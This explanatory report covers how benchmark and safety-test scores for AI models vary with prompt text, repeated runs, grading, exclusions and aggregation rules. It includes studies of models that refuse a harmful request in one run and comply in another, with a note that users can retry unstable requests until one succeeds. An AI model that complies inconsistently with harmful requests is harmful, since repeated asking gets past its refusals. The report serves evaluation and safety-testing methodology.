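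Different models lost accuracy on different questions. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation was 0.00 between two models' changes and 0.73 between two halves of one model's answers. Questions that other models flagged as ambiguous were no more likely to be affected. Evaluators therefore have no common set of fragile questions to repair or remove for every model. A model's uncertainty about a question modestly predicted how much its accuracy would change, but not the direction of the change.

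Random letters are an artificial test, but real web pages and earlier questions from the same benchmark also made GPT-5.4 unstable. Even ten tokens of made-up words had some effect.

Reasoning made the models more stable. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to work step by step on MMLU-Pro, its instability fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4. A low level of reasoning also made GPT-5.4 much more stable, although higher levels didn't eliminate the instability. Since developers often publish scores with reasoning turned on, the table probably overstates the instability of those scores.

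### Refusals that change from run to run

Safety tests have a similar problem when a model refuses a harmful request in one run and complies in another. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how often this happened with 876 harmful requests from two public benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench. Four models answered each request 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

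Larsen counts a flip if a request received at least two different labels. The study's stability index is the share of responses with the most common label:

stability index = (number of responses with the most common label) / 20

The model refused one request for copyrighted material twice, partly complied 11 times and fully complied seven times, so the request's index is 11/20, or 0.55. Larsen calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8.

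| Model | Flips across all 20 settings | Flips at temperature 0 | Flips at temperature 1 | Index below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% | 11.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% | 12.0% |

The flip rate of 18–28% depends heavily on the number of runs. If a model departs from its usual response 5% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one flip is about 23% in five runs and 64% in 20. The stability index is easier to interpret because it equals the chance that one randomly chosen run gives the most common label. The models' average index was between 0.938 and 0.965, so a single run would give a less common label for about 4% to 6% of requests.

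How often answers flipped also depended on the subject. In an exploratory analysis, 89.3% of the 112 copyright-related requests were unstable, while none of the 15 on self-harm were. Larsen suggests that models answer less consistently where the boundary of harm is unclear. Counting partial compliance as refusal lowers the average flip rate from 24.9% to 11.4%, and counting it as compliance lowers it to 17.8%.

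Some flips at temperature zero came from the hardware. Llama gave identical text in all five runs for 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 did for 17.6%. When all five responses were identical, any difference in their labels had to come from the judge. The judge gave mixed labels in one of these 643 cases for Llama and nine of 154 for Qwen 2.5.

The judge's noise could account for many of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature zero. Nine of them definitely came from the judge. If the judge were equally inconsistent on all 876 requests, it alone would produce about 51 flips. That is a rough extrapolation from a small sample, but it makes Qwen 2.5's flip rate at temperature zero weak evidence about the model itself.

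All four models are small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so these rates may not hold for the largest models. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that very small models, such as Qwen3-0.6B, were several times more sensitive to wording than larger ones, such as Qwen3-8B. But that result concerns rewording rather than repeated runs, and its larger Qwen models were no bigger than some of Larsen's small models.

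### Is the sensitivity real or a grading error?

Concern about prompt wording predates these studies. As Zhang and colleagues recount, Sclar and colleagues showed in 2024 that formatting changes that don't affect meaning could shift accuracy by up to 76 points. The same year, Mizrahi and colleagues argued that evaluators should use many prompts because a single one is too fragile a basis for an evaluation.

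Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, objected that much of this sensitivity came from crude grading. Many earlier studies looked for an answer in a fixed format, or compared the probabilities a model gave to the answer options instead of having it write an answer. A change of template could then lower a model's score even when the model could answer correctly.

One paper tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% under the usual grading, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model graded the written answers against the key instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the second method, which is impossible with such a small standard deviation and is probably a misprint for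 1.7.) The rankings of four open models also became much more consistent across templates, with their average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

A grading program can work as well as a language model if its designers anticipate different formats. On the MATH benchmark, where the program recognised equivalent mathematical expressions, its results were about as stable as the language model's. Hua and colleagues found that better grading also made older models' results more stable. The standard deviation for Llama 2 fell from 14 to 2 points, so the improvement isn't simply due to newer models being more robust.

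This is strong evidence that crude grading exaggerated changes in average scores, but much weaker evidence that individual answers are stable. For each benchmark, the team had people grade one model's answers to 50 questions. Only 73% of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates, and on GPQA Diamond only 52% did. Hua and colleagues describe this agreement as high, but even with human graders, the verdict changed at least once for more than a quarter of the questions. The average stayed steady because these changes cancelled out, as they did in Zhang's experiment.

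The 2026 studies graded answers in different ways, so the objection doesn't apply to all of them equally. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several open models with typos, extra characters, added context and paraphrases. On multiple-choice benchmarks, it asked for the answer letter, so some of the measured losses could come from answers in the wrong format. *CreditAudit* (Song, An and colleagues, 2026) varied the system prompt and extracted answers with a fixed rule rather than a judge, to keep a judge's inconsistency from affecting the results.

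| Study | What varied | How it graded answers | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | 12 templates | People, for the result shown here | 27% of questions flipped |
| Zhang and colleagues | Meaningless text | GPT-5.4-mini | Instability of 0.8 to 13.6 points |
| Larsen | Temperature and seed | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 18–28% of requests flipped |
| Romanou and colleagues | Typos, padding, context, wording | Requested answer letter on multiple-choice tests | Up to half of a model's score variance |
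| Song and colleagues | System prompt | Fixed extraction rule | Standard deviation of 0.63 to 2.63 points |

Zhang's results are the least likely to be grading errors. The grader was a language model that could recognise differently worded answers. It also graded the answers given without the text, so the noise correction covers its random mistakes. Larsen's judge was noisier, but 17.5% of requests still flipped when only responses on which two different judges agreed were counted, down from 26.8% for the same two models without that restriction.

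Romanou and colleagues found that typos and spacing errors affected most models more than paraphrasing did. The most damaging error lowered scores by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5, compared with 0.4 and 5.7 for the most damaging paraphrase. These figures are for the worst of several changes, so typical losses would be smaller. The researchers ran each condition only once, and they acknowledge that their estimate of sensitivity to wording therefore includes some run-to-run noise.

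Replacing a crude grading program with a language model could also introduce new instability. *JudgeSense* (2026) argues that evaluators need to measure the judge's sensitivity instead of assuming it is negligible. In Hua's experiment, the judge agreed closely with people, and a second judge gave nearly the same results. But the task was only to compare an answer with a key. Deciding which of two open-ended answers is better, or whether a response partly complies with a harmful request, leaves more room for disagreement.

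The objection is therefore largely right about average scores, but wrong if it is taken to mean that a model's individual answers hardly change. This matters most when someone relies on individual answers, such as an evaluator deciding which prompts are unstable enough to exclude from the score.

### Has reliability risen as fast as accuracy?

An AI agent that answers inconsistently can also act inconsistently, such as by granting a refund to one customer and refusing it to another in the same situation. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026. They used τ-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service test that OpenAI used for GPT-5, and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves browsing the web and working with files. They kept only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other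 researchers had found errors in the rest.

Their 12 measures fall into four groups:

- **Consistency:** whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and cost about the same.
- **Robustness:** whether accuracy holds up when instructions have different wording, tools fail or data formats change.
- **Predictability:** whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success.
- **Safety:** how often the agent breaks rules and how serious the violations are.

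The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, since an average could hide rare but severe failures.

They ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs, its outcome consistency on that task is:

consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. An earlier version of the paper used a faulty formula that gave zero to every task with mixed results. The project's website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, explains the correction. The corrected scores are slightly too high, because an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would still average 0.2 over five runs.

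The researchers conclude that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. It rose moderately on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled failing tools well, but several lost accuracy when the researchers reworded the instructions.

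How far reliability lags behind accuracy depends on how the two are compared. Across the 15 agents on Princeton's website, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. But the lowest reliability score is already much closer to the maximum. The best reliability score closes 58% of the distance between the lowest score and a perfect one, compared with 76% for accuracy, so reliability still lags, but by less than the raw ranges suggest.

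The definition of consistency also affects the trend, because an agent that always fails counts as perfectly consistent. The agent with 16.7% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.80, one with 50.3% accuracy has 0.55, and one with 80.0% has 0.85. A model can therefore become less consistent because it has started to solve some tasks some of the time, which most users would consider an improvement. About three quarters of the difference in overall reliability between the lowest- and highest-scoring agents comes from predictability, and about a fifth from consistency.

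Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that models will become largely consistent as they master each task. They tested nine open models on six datasets with 24 variations in wording, examples, temperature and added noise. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in how often a model gave the same answer under all 24. On IMDB, an easy task in which models judge whether film reviews are positive, accuracy was 95–97% and models answered 81–94% of the questions consistently. If errors had fallen at random, only 33–54% would have been answered consistently.

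Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be consistent, but note that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Higher accuracy doesn't always make a model more stable. Zhang and colleagues compared Google's Gemma 4 12B before and after its final training and found that accuracy on MMLU rose from 58.5% to 78.5%, but so did worst-tail degradation, from 24.5 to 40.7 points.

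Much of the strong correlation that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found comes from comparing very easy tasks with very hard ones. It is less useful for choosing between two models with similar scores. On BoolQ, a reading-comprehension test, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy, but the larger model answered 78% of the questions consistently and the smaller one 56%.

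## What happens to a score when unstable prompts are left out or repeated runs are merged?

An evaluator who runs every item several times will get mixed verdicts on some. To produce a single score, the evaluator can leave those items out, or keep them and merge the runs into one verdict by a rule such as majority vote. Both methods have legitimate uses but can change a score by much more than ordinary noise does.

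### How far can exclusion move a score?

If an evaluator excludes a share *f* of the items, the score on the whole benchmark is a weighted average:

full score = (1 − *f*) × score on kept items + *f* × score on excluded items

The effect of the exclusion is the difference between the published score and the full one:

score on kept items − full score = *f* × (score on kept items − score on excluded items)

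The two scores on the right can't differ by more than 100 percentage points, so the effect can't be larger than *f*. Excluding 5% of the items changes the score by at most 5 points, and the change is that large only if the model gets every kept item right and every excluded item wrong, or the reverse.

Suppose a safety test has 1,000 harmful requests. On 900 of them the model behaves consistently, and it complies with 2% of these. On the other 100 its behaviour varies, and it complies 40% of the time:

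full compliance rate = 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%

If the evaluators exclude the 100 unstable requests, they will report 2.0%. The full rate is only 3.8 points higher, well within the 10-point limit, but it is almost three times the published rate. On safety tests, where low percentages are normal, a small change in points can be a large change in risk. The unstable requests are also easy to exploit, because a user can ask again. With a 40% chance of success each time, a user who tries three times will succeed at least once in 78% of cases.

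Excluding unstable items tends to push a score away from 50%. The model described earlier, which always solves 300 of 500 items and has a 50% chance on the rest, would score 100% instead of 80%. A weaker model that always fails 300 items and has a 50% chance on the rest would score 0% instead of 20%. Most models comply with harmful requests less than half the time, so excluding unstable items from a safety test will usually make them look safer.

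*f* depends on what counts as unstable. In Larsen's experiment, the number of harmful requests that received mixed verdicts was more than twice the number that fell below the study's stability threshold. An evaluator who chooses the definition after seeing the results can therefore choose how much to leave out. The number of runs also affects *f*, because a few runs will often miss rare changes in verdict.

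Exclusion also makes models harder to compare, because they are unstable on different items. If evaluators remove each model's own unstable items, they score each model on a different set. They could instead remove every item that is unstable for at least one model, but few items may remain. With ten models, each unstable on a random 10% of the items, they would have to remove about 65% of the benchmark.

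### Reasons for leaving items out

Evaluators may have four different reasons for an exclusion:

- The test environment fails, for example because a coding task needs network access that the evaluator has blocked.
- The item is wrong or ambiguous. OpenAI estimates that this is true of about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro.
- The grader is inconsistent and gives different verdicts on the same answer.
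- The model is inconsistent and gives a right answer in one run and a wrong one in another.

Leaving out prompts removes information about the model only when they are excluded because the model answers them inconsistently. The other three kinds of fault are in the test, so a score that leaves out the affected items can be more accurate than the full score.

It is often better to repair a fault than to exclude the item. When OpenAI tested GPT-5 on MultiChallenge, a benchmark of long conversations, it found that the default grader, GPT-4o, frequently marked answers wrongly. OpenAI switched to o3-mini, which was more accurate on the answers OpenAI inspected. This let it keep all the items. But both repairs and exclusions can make new scores incomparable with old ones. *When Benchmarks Leak* (Chai, Yu and Sakuma, 2026) makes this point about removing items that a model may have seen in training.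 It adds that no detector finds every leaked item, so some will remain and continue to inflate the score.

A failure of the test environment can be hard to distinguish from a failure of the model. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) describes a case in which how the failures were classified made a large difference to the score. ARC Prize is a nonprofit that makes reasoning puzzles intended to be easy for people and hard for AI. When it ran o3 at high reasoning effort on 100 puzzles, the model returned only 37 answers. On most of the others, it failed to respond or ran out of time.

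At high effort, o3 solved 82% of the 37 puzzles it answered, or about 30. If the 63 missing answers count as failures, its score is about 30%. At medium effort, it returned 93 answers and scored 53%, with the seven missing ones counted as wrong. High effort therefore scores much higher than medium if the evaluator excludes missing answers, but much lower if they count as failures.

The unanswered puzzles were probably harder than the rest. ARC Prize found that the earliest answers to come back were more often right, and that models using less computing power were less likely to solve the unanswered puzzles. It kept the high-effort results off its leaderboard and published them separately, with a warning that they probably overstated the model's true ability.

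Excluding faulty items can also introduce bias if evaluators look for faults only among the items that a particular model failed. For example, a benchmark might have 1,000 items, 100 of which are so faulty that passing them is a matter of luck. Two equally good models, A and B, each solve 80% of the 900 sound items and pass 50 of the faulty ones, so both score 77%. A's developer then checks A's failures and removes the 50 faulty items among them. If B's luck was independent of A's, B loses about 25 passes, while A loses none.

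| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 items | 77.0% | 77.0% |
| Without the faulty items that A failed | 81.1% | 78.4% |
| Without any faulty items | 80.0% | 80.0% |

Every item the developer removed was faulty, but A now appears almost 3 points better than B. The developer could avoid this by checking a random sample of all items, or by having reviewers judge items without knowing which ones A failed.

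OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified also started from one model's failures, covering 138 problems that o3 hadn't solved consistently. OpenAI used the audit as a reason to retire the benchmark rather than to raise o3's score, so this bias didn't give o3 an advantage. But an audit of failures is much better at finding tests that reject correct solutions than tests that accept wrong ones.

### The 23 tasks missing from GPT-5's score

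When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it called the model state-of-the-art in coding and gave its score on SWE-bench Verified as 74.9%. That score covers 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so *f* is 4.6%. The possible range for the full score is:

- all 23 omitted tasks failed: 0.954 × 74.9% ≈ 71.5%
- all 23 omitted tasks passed: 0.954 × 74.9% + 4.6% ≈ 76.1%

Two days earlier, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) had reported 74.5% on all 500 tasks. GPT-5, which led by 0.4 points, would stay ahead on the full benchmark only if it passed at least 16 of the 23 omitted tasks. At its usual success rate, it would pass about 17. Claude Opus 4.1 could have scored anywhere from 73.3% to 78.1% on OpenAI's 477 tasks, depending on how many of the omitted 23 it had passed.

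The omission therefore made it impossible to tell which model scored higher. It mattered less for judging which model was better, because a score of about 75% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 1.9 points. A lead of 0.4 points would have been very weak evidence even if both companies had used every task.

OpenAI disclosed the exclusion in the caption under its chart and listed all 23 tasks in a footnote, so anyone able to run those tasks could test GPT-5 on them. In the caption, OpenAI wrote that the tasks' solutions "did not reliably pass on our infrastructure", while in the footnote it wrote that the tasks "could not run". If "solutions" means the known correct fixes, as seems likely, both explanations describe a problem with the test environment, not with GPT-5.

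There is also good evidence that OpenAI didn't choose the 477 tasks to suit GPT-5. It had already used the same number for o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic mentioned OpenAI's 477-problem subset before GPT-5 came out.

Other evaluators have left out tasks for similar reasons. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks. The other 16 don't run reliably on its systems, mostly because their tests need network access or their software versions conflict. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic used 489 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then fixed the problems and ran all 500 for later models.

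Epoch AI also calculated that its own exclusion could change a score by at most 3.2 points, which would happen if a model solved every kept task and none of the 16 excluded ones. To estimate a realistic effect, it used GPT-5 Mini's results from a leaderboard run by the benchmark's developers, where all 500 tasks worked well enough to count. GPT-5 Mini scored 59.9% on the full set and 59.8% without the 16 tasks. By the formula above, it must have passed about ten of the 16, close to its success rate on the rest.

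This check covers a single model, but its result fits the cause of the exclusions. A software conflict has little to do with how hard a bug is to fix, whereas timeouts often happen on hard problems. If OpenAI's 23 tasks resemble Epoch AI's 16, GPT-5's full score was probably much closer to 74.9% than to 71.5%.

### A benchmark that removes inconsistent verdicts

Some benchmarks exclude unstable results by design. *Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) builds a test from 1,000 real chatbot conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. For each conversation, GPT-5.2 wrote about 13 rubrics, which are yes-or-no criteria for a good answer. Three other models judged the answers of 16 models against these rubrics. A model's score is the percentage of rubrics it passes.

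The researchers then removed several kinds of rubric:

- those that all 16 models passed, or that all 16 failed
- those that the two best models failed and the worst model passed
- those whose verdict changed across three runs at temperature zero

They also dropped any conversation that had no rubrics left. Altogether, they removed 4,512 of the 12,920 rubrics (34.9%) and 19 of the 1,000 conversations. They don't say how many of those rubrics were removed for being unstable, so readers can't calculate how much that filter alone could have changed the scores.

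The filter for unstable rubrics seems meant to catch inconsistent grading, but it may also catch changes in the model's answers. The researchers applied it to answers from one model, Qwen3-30B, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. They don't say whether Qwen3-30B wrote new answers for each of the three runs. If it did, some verdicts changed because the answers differed, not because the judge was inconsistent. A rubric that was unstable for this model and judge could also be stable for another pair.

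Malaquias Junior and colleagues report that the filters increased the average gap between neighbouring models by 47%, from 2.22 to 3.26 points, and present this as an improvement in the benchmark's ability to tell models apart. But removing rubrics on which every model gets the same verdict widens the gaps automatically, because the same differences are then divided by a smaller total. If all the removed rubrics had been of that kind, the gaps would have grown by 12,920 / 8,408 − 1, or 54%. So the wider gaps aren't evidence that the remaining rubrics measure quality better.

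The judges' agreement is more informative. The two judges that agreed least gave 14 of the 16 models the same rank before filtering and all 16 the same rank afterwards. However, the researchers chose which rubrics to remove using the results of these same 16 models. A fairer test would use models whose results were not used in the filtering.

They disclose all of these rules and have released the code and a fixed list of the rubrics they removed, so anyone can restore those rubrics and compute the full scores. New models are scored on the same set, so a developer can't have rubrics removed because its own model was inconsistent on them.

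### Merging several runs into one verdict

Instead of leaving out an unstable item, an evaluator can run it several times and combine the results. The choice of rule can matter more than the choice of model. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving an item in any one run, and the evaluator runs it five times:

| Rule for success | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Single run | *p* | 80% |
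| Majority vote (at least three of five) | 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵ | 94% |
| At least one success | 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ | 99.97% |
| Success in all five runs | *p*⁵ | 33% |

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, so pass@1 is the ordinary single-run score. Pass@5 here is 99.97%.

The four rules give different scores only because the model is inconsistent. If it always solved 80% of a benchmark's items and always failed the others, all four would give 80%. The gap between the share of items solved at least once and the share solved every time is therefore a useful sign of how unstable a model is, and evaluators can publish both figures without extra runs.

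Majority voting exaggerates whatever a model usually does. It raises the success rate on items where the model is right more than half the time and lowers it on the rest. At a 40% chance per run, a majority of five succeeds only 32% of the time. On a safety test, this can hide harmful behaviour. In the earlier example with 1,000 harmful requests, assume that the model always complies with 18 of the 900 stable ones and always refuses the other 882. With five runs of each request, the results are:

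| A request counts as harmful compliance if the model complies in | Compliance rate |
|---|---|
| a single run | 5.8% |
| most of the five runs | 5.0% |
| at least one of the five runs | 11.0% |
| all five runs | 1.9% |

With many more runs, the majority figure would fall towards 1.8%, because the model refuses each of the 100 unstable requests more often than it complies. Majority voting would then hide these requests almost as completely as excluding them, even though the evaluators could truthfully say they had tested all 1,000.

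The right rule depends on how people will use the model. Pass@k suits programming or mathematics if a test suite or proof checker can reliably pick out the correct attempt. It also suits tests of misuse, since someone who wants harmful instructions can try repeatedly and needs only one success. Success in every run is a better standard for a customer-service agent that has to handle the same request correctly each time. Majority voting makes sense if the finished product will run the model several times and vote, which multiplies the cost. For most other uses, the single-run average is closest to what a user will experience.

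For questions with many possible answers, evaluators often take the model's most common answer as its final one. They call this consensus, so "cons@64" means the most common of 64 answers. The consensus can be correct even when most of the answers are wrong. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and spreads its mistakes over dozens of different wrong answers, the consensus will almost always be right.

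A developer can avoid confusion by reporting both the single-attempt score and the merged score. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reports that o4-mini, when it could run Python code, scored 99.5% on AIME 2025 in a single attempt and 100% by consensus of eight. The choice of scoring rule hardly matters here because the model rarely makes a mistake.

### The dispute over Grok 3's chart

The choice mattered much more in February 2025, when xAI introduced its Grok 3 models. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reports a score of 93.3% for Grok 3 on AIME 2025, labeled "cons@64". The company's chart showed only a single-attempt score for OpenAI's o3-mini at high reasoning effort. An OpenAI employee complained on X that the comparison was unfair.

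Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives the figures on both bases:

| Model | Single attempt | Most common of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini (high) | 86.6% | not given |

Both Grok models score below o3-mini on single attempts, but their consensus scores are higher than its single-attempt score. Consensus added 16 points to Grok 3's score. A 7-point gain from consensus would have put o3-mini slightly ahead of Grok 3 on consensus scores too.

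Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that the company had followed OpenAI's own practice. He had a point about the chart format, since OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, the announcement of its o1 model, shows single-attempt accuracy as solid bars and the majority vote of 64 samples as shaded regions. xAI had also published its single-attempt scores and named the majority-vote rule, "cons@64", in its text, although few readers outside the field would know the term.

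Data Phoenix argues that OpenAI's precedent doesn't justify xAI's comparison. OpenAI had shown that o3-mini with one attempt could beat the older o1 even when o1 used consensus across multiple attempts. The extra attempts helped the losing model, which made OpenAI's result more convincing, but in xAI's chart they helped the winning model.

Other participants in the dispute pointed out that equal numbers of attempts don't guarantee a fair comparison either, because one model may use far more computing power per attempt than another, and developers rarely disclose how much. This is a reason to report cost alongside accuracy, but it doesn't make a consensus score comparable with a single-attempt score.

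The chart was misleading about AIME 2025, but Grok 3 was not necessarily a weak model. According to *Grok 3 Scales Up*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Grok 3 mini in its usual mode beat o3-mini at high effort on AIME 2024, GPQA and LiveCodeBench. xAI could have made a good case using only matching scores. AIME 2025 was also a poor test of which model was better because it has only 30 problems, so a single-run score of 80% has a standard error of about 7 points.

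### Choosing the best prompt after seeing the scores

An evaluator who has tried several wordings can average the results or report only the best one. The best score is likely to be partly luck, as is the best of several runs. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts on 200 questions, and the model's true accuracy is 80% with each prompt. The standard error of each score is 2.8 points. If the noise were independent, the best of the 20 scores would be about 5.3 points too high on average. But the prompts are tested on the same questions, so they share some of the noise. With a correlation of 0.5 between scores, the best would be about 3.7 points too high on average.

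Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, tested how often the winning prompt changes. They wrote 20 prompts for GSM8K and 20 for MMLU, and ran them on three small open models at temperature zero. For each model and benchmark, they compared the prompts on five random samples of questions.

Even with 200 questions per sample, the five samples produced three to five different winners. The most frequent winner came first in only one to three of the five samples. Yet the overall rankings were fairly similar, with average correlations between 0.60 and 0.91. Du and colleagues explain that bad prompts were easy to identify, but the good ones scored so similarly that small differences in the questions changed their order. Choosing a prompt this way can therefore be sensible for avoiding a bad one, but the winner's score is a poor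 estimate of its score on new questions.

The paper proposes a more cautious method, which subtracts a penalty from a prompt's average score if its results vary a lot between samples. It tests the method by choosing prompts on four of the samples and scoring them on the fifth. The new method did better than picking the highest average in six of the 18 settings, worse in four and the same in eight. The paper describes it as consistently matching or improving on the simpler method for GSM8K, but it did worse in two of the nine GSM8K settings. Its advantage is therefore uncertain. The usual safeguard, computing the final score on separate questions, is more reliable and works with either method.

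Developers also choose prompts and settings for the benchmarks in their announcements. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short prompt that emphasised checking solutions thoroughly, and it reports that the same prompt didn't help o3. OpenAI doesn't say which problems it tested this on. Tailoring the prompt to each model is defensible, since a business would probably do the same. But if OpenAI compared prompts on the benchmark's own tasks, a small part of GPT-5's 74.9% score could be luck.

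Anthropic similarly reported the higher of Claude Opus 4.1's scores with and without extended thinking, where the model reasons at length before answering. On SWE-bench Verified, the higher score came without extended thinking. If the two settings were equally good and their noise independent, picking the higher score would add about 1 point on average, more than twice the gap between Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.

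## What does an average over languages conceal?

Developers usually test a model's multilingual ability by running the same benchmark in several languages and publishing the macro-average, which counts every language equally.

Suppose a developer compares an old model with a new one in ten languages. In eight languages the score rises from 90% to 93%, and in the other two it falls from 50% to 44%:

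- old model: (8 × 90 + 2 × 50) / 10 = 82.0%
- new model: (8 × 93 + 2 × 44) / 10 = 83.2%

The developer can accurately announce that multilingual performance has improved by 1.2 points, even though the new model does worse in two of the languages, where the old model already got half the answers wrong.

When every language has equal weight in an average, adding more languages makes a bad result in any one of them harder to see. In a benchmark with 40 languages, a model's score can drop 20 points in one language and its average will fall by only half a point.

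### Other ways to summarise the same scores

A developer could summarise the ten scores in several other ways. The speaker-weighted mean depends on the weak languages' share of speakers, so the table gives it for two assumed shares.

| Summary | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-average | 82.0 | 83.2 | +1.2 |
| Speaker-weighted mean (5% speak the weak languages) | 88.0 | 90.6 | +2.6 |
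| Speaker-weighted mean (40% speak the weak languages) | 74.0 | 73.4 | −0.6 |
| Minimum | 50 | 44 | −6 |
| Best-to-worst gap | 40 | 49 | +9 |
| Standard deviation | 16.0 | 19.6 | +3.6 |

The speaker-weighted mean multiplies each language's score by its share of speakers. It estimates what a randomly chosen speaker would experience if everyone used the model equally often and in their own language. If a share *w* of speakers use the two weak languages, the mean changes by 3(1 − *w*) − 6*w*, or 3 − 9*w*, points, so the new model has the higher mean whenever *w* is below one third. Small languages have little effect on this mean, and the developer decides whether to count native speakers, all speakers or current customers.

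The minimum shows how well the model does in its worst language, but not in the other nine. If the score in one of the two weak languages had risen to 90%, the minimum would still be 44%. Adding a language can also lower the minimum but never raise it, so a developer judged on the minimum has a reason to test fewer languages.

Noise also lowers the minimum score. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 80% in each of ten languages and answers 200 questions per language. If the noise is independent across languages, the lowest of the ten scores will be about 4.4 points too low on average. The gap between the best and worst scores will average about 8.7 points, even though the model is equally good in every language.

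The gap and the standard deviation measure how spread out the scores are, but not how good they are. A model that scores 30% in every language has a gap of zero. The gap also shrinks if the model gets worse in its best languages. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to most measures of spread, including the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It runs from 0, when all scores are equal, to 1. The model with the lowest Gini coefficient in the study still had an average best-to-worst gap of about a third of its mean score.

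Some measures combine the average score with the spread across languages. One, from the economist Amartya Sen, multiplies the mean by 1 minus the Gini coefficient. In the example, the Gini coefficient rises from 0.078 to 0.094, so Sen's measure falls from 75.6 to 75.4. The old model is therefore just ahead on Sen's measure, whereas the new one is ahead on the macro-average. But a score of 75.4 is hard to interpret.

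A developer also has to choose whether to compare successes or mistakes. If a model scores 95% in English and 85% in another language, the developer can accurately say that it keeps 89% of its English performance, while a critic can accurately say that it makes three times as many mistakes in the other language. The difference between the two comparisons grows as the English score approaches 100%.

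### How large are the measured gaps?

For *DEPART*, Uppadhyay and colleagues tested seven open models on 15 benchmarks, which together cover 63 languages. They grouped the languages into five tiers by how much digital text and labelled data each has. These are the average scores:

| Resource tier | Understanding | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fewest resources) | 43.2% | 38.2% | 42.1% |
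| 2 | 45.8% | 49.7% | 47.2% |
| 3 | 53.6% | 52.7% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 54.2% | 66.7% | 60.4% |
| 5 (most resources) | 68.0% | 71.4% | 69.6% |

According to the paper, the average score "nearly doubles" from the lowest tier to the highest on both kinds of task. That is fair for reasoning, where the top score is 1.87 times the bottom one, but the ratio is only 1.57 for understanding and 1.65 overall. However, the understanding tests are multiple-choice, and guessing would score 25% on questions with four options. The top tier is 43 points above that level and the bottom tier 18, a ratio of about 2.4. This calculation is rough because the benchmarks don't all have four options.

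The table leaves out tier 0 of the classification, which covers languages with almost no data, so the full gap may be larger.

Part of the difference between tiers could arise because they were tested on different benchmarks, several of which cover only Indian languages and English. Uppadhyay and colleagues checked this by rescaling the scores within each benchmark before comparing tiers. The average still rose from each tier to the next, and all ten differences between pairs of tiers were statistically significant on both kinds of task.

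Languages that were hard for one model also tended to be hard for the others. Kendall's W measures how closely the models' language rankings match, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. It ranged from 0.31 to 0.91 across the benchmarks, with a median of about 0.75. If the gaps between languages were only noise, the rankings would have been unrelated.

Most of the differences between languages were also predictable. Features such as a language's script, family, resource tier and distance from English accounted for 79% of the variation between languages on understanding tasks and 92% on reasoning tasks. Some of that fit may be accidental, because there are many scripts and families and only 63 languages. But a developer can make a good guess about which languages would lower a benchmark's average without running it.

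Averaging across benchmarks can also conceal differences. On understanding tasks, two thirds of the variance in scores came from some models being better than others overall, but on reasoning tasks, the largest share (46.3%) came from models doing relatively well on some benchmarks and relatively badly on others. Uppadhyay and colleagues conclude that a single multilingual reasoning score is misleading and that developers should report each benchmark separately.

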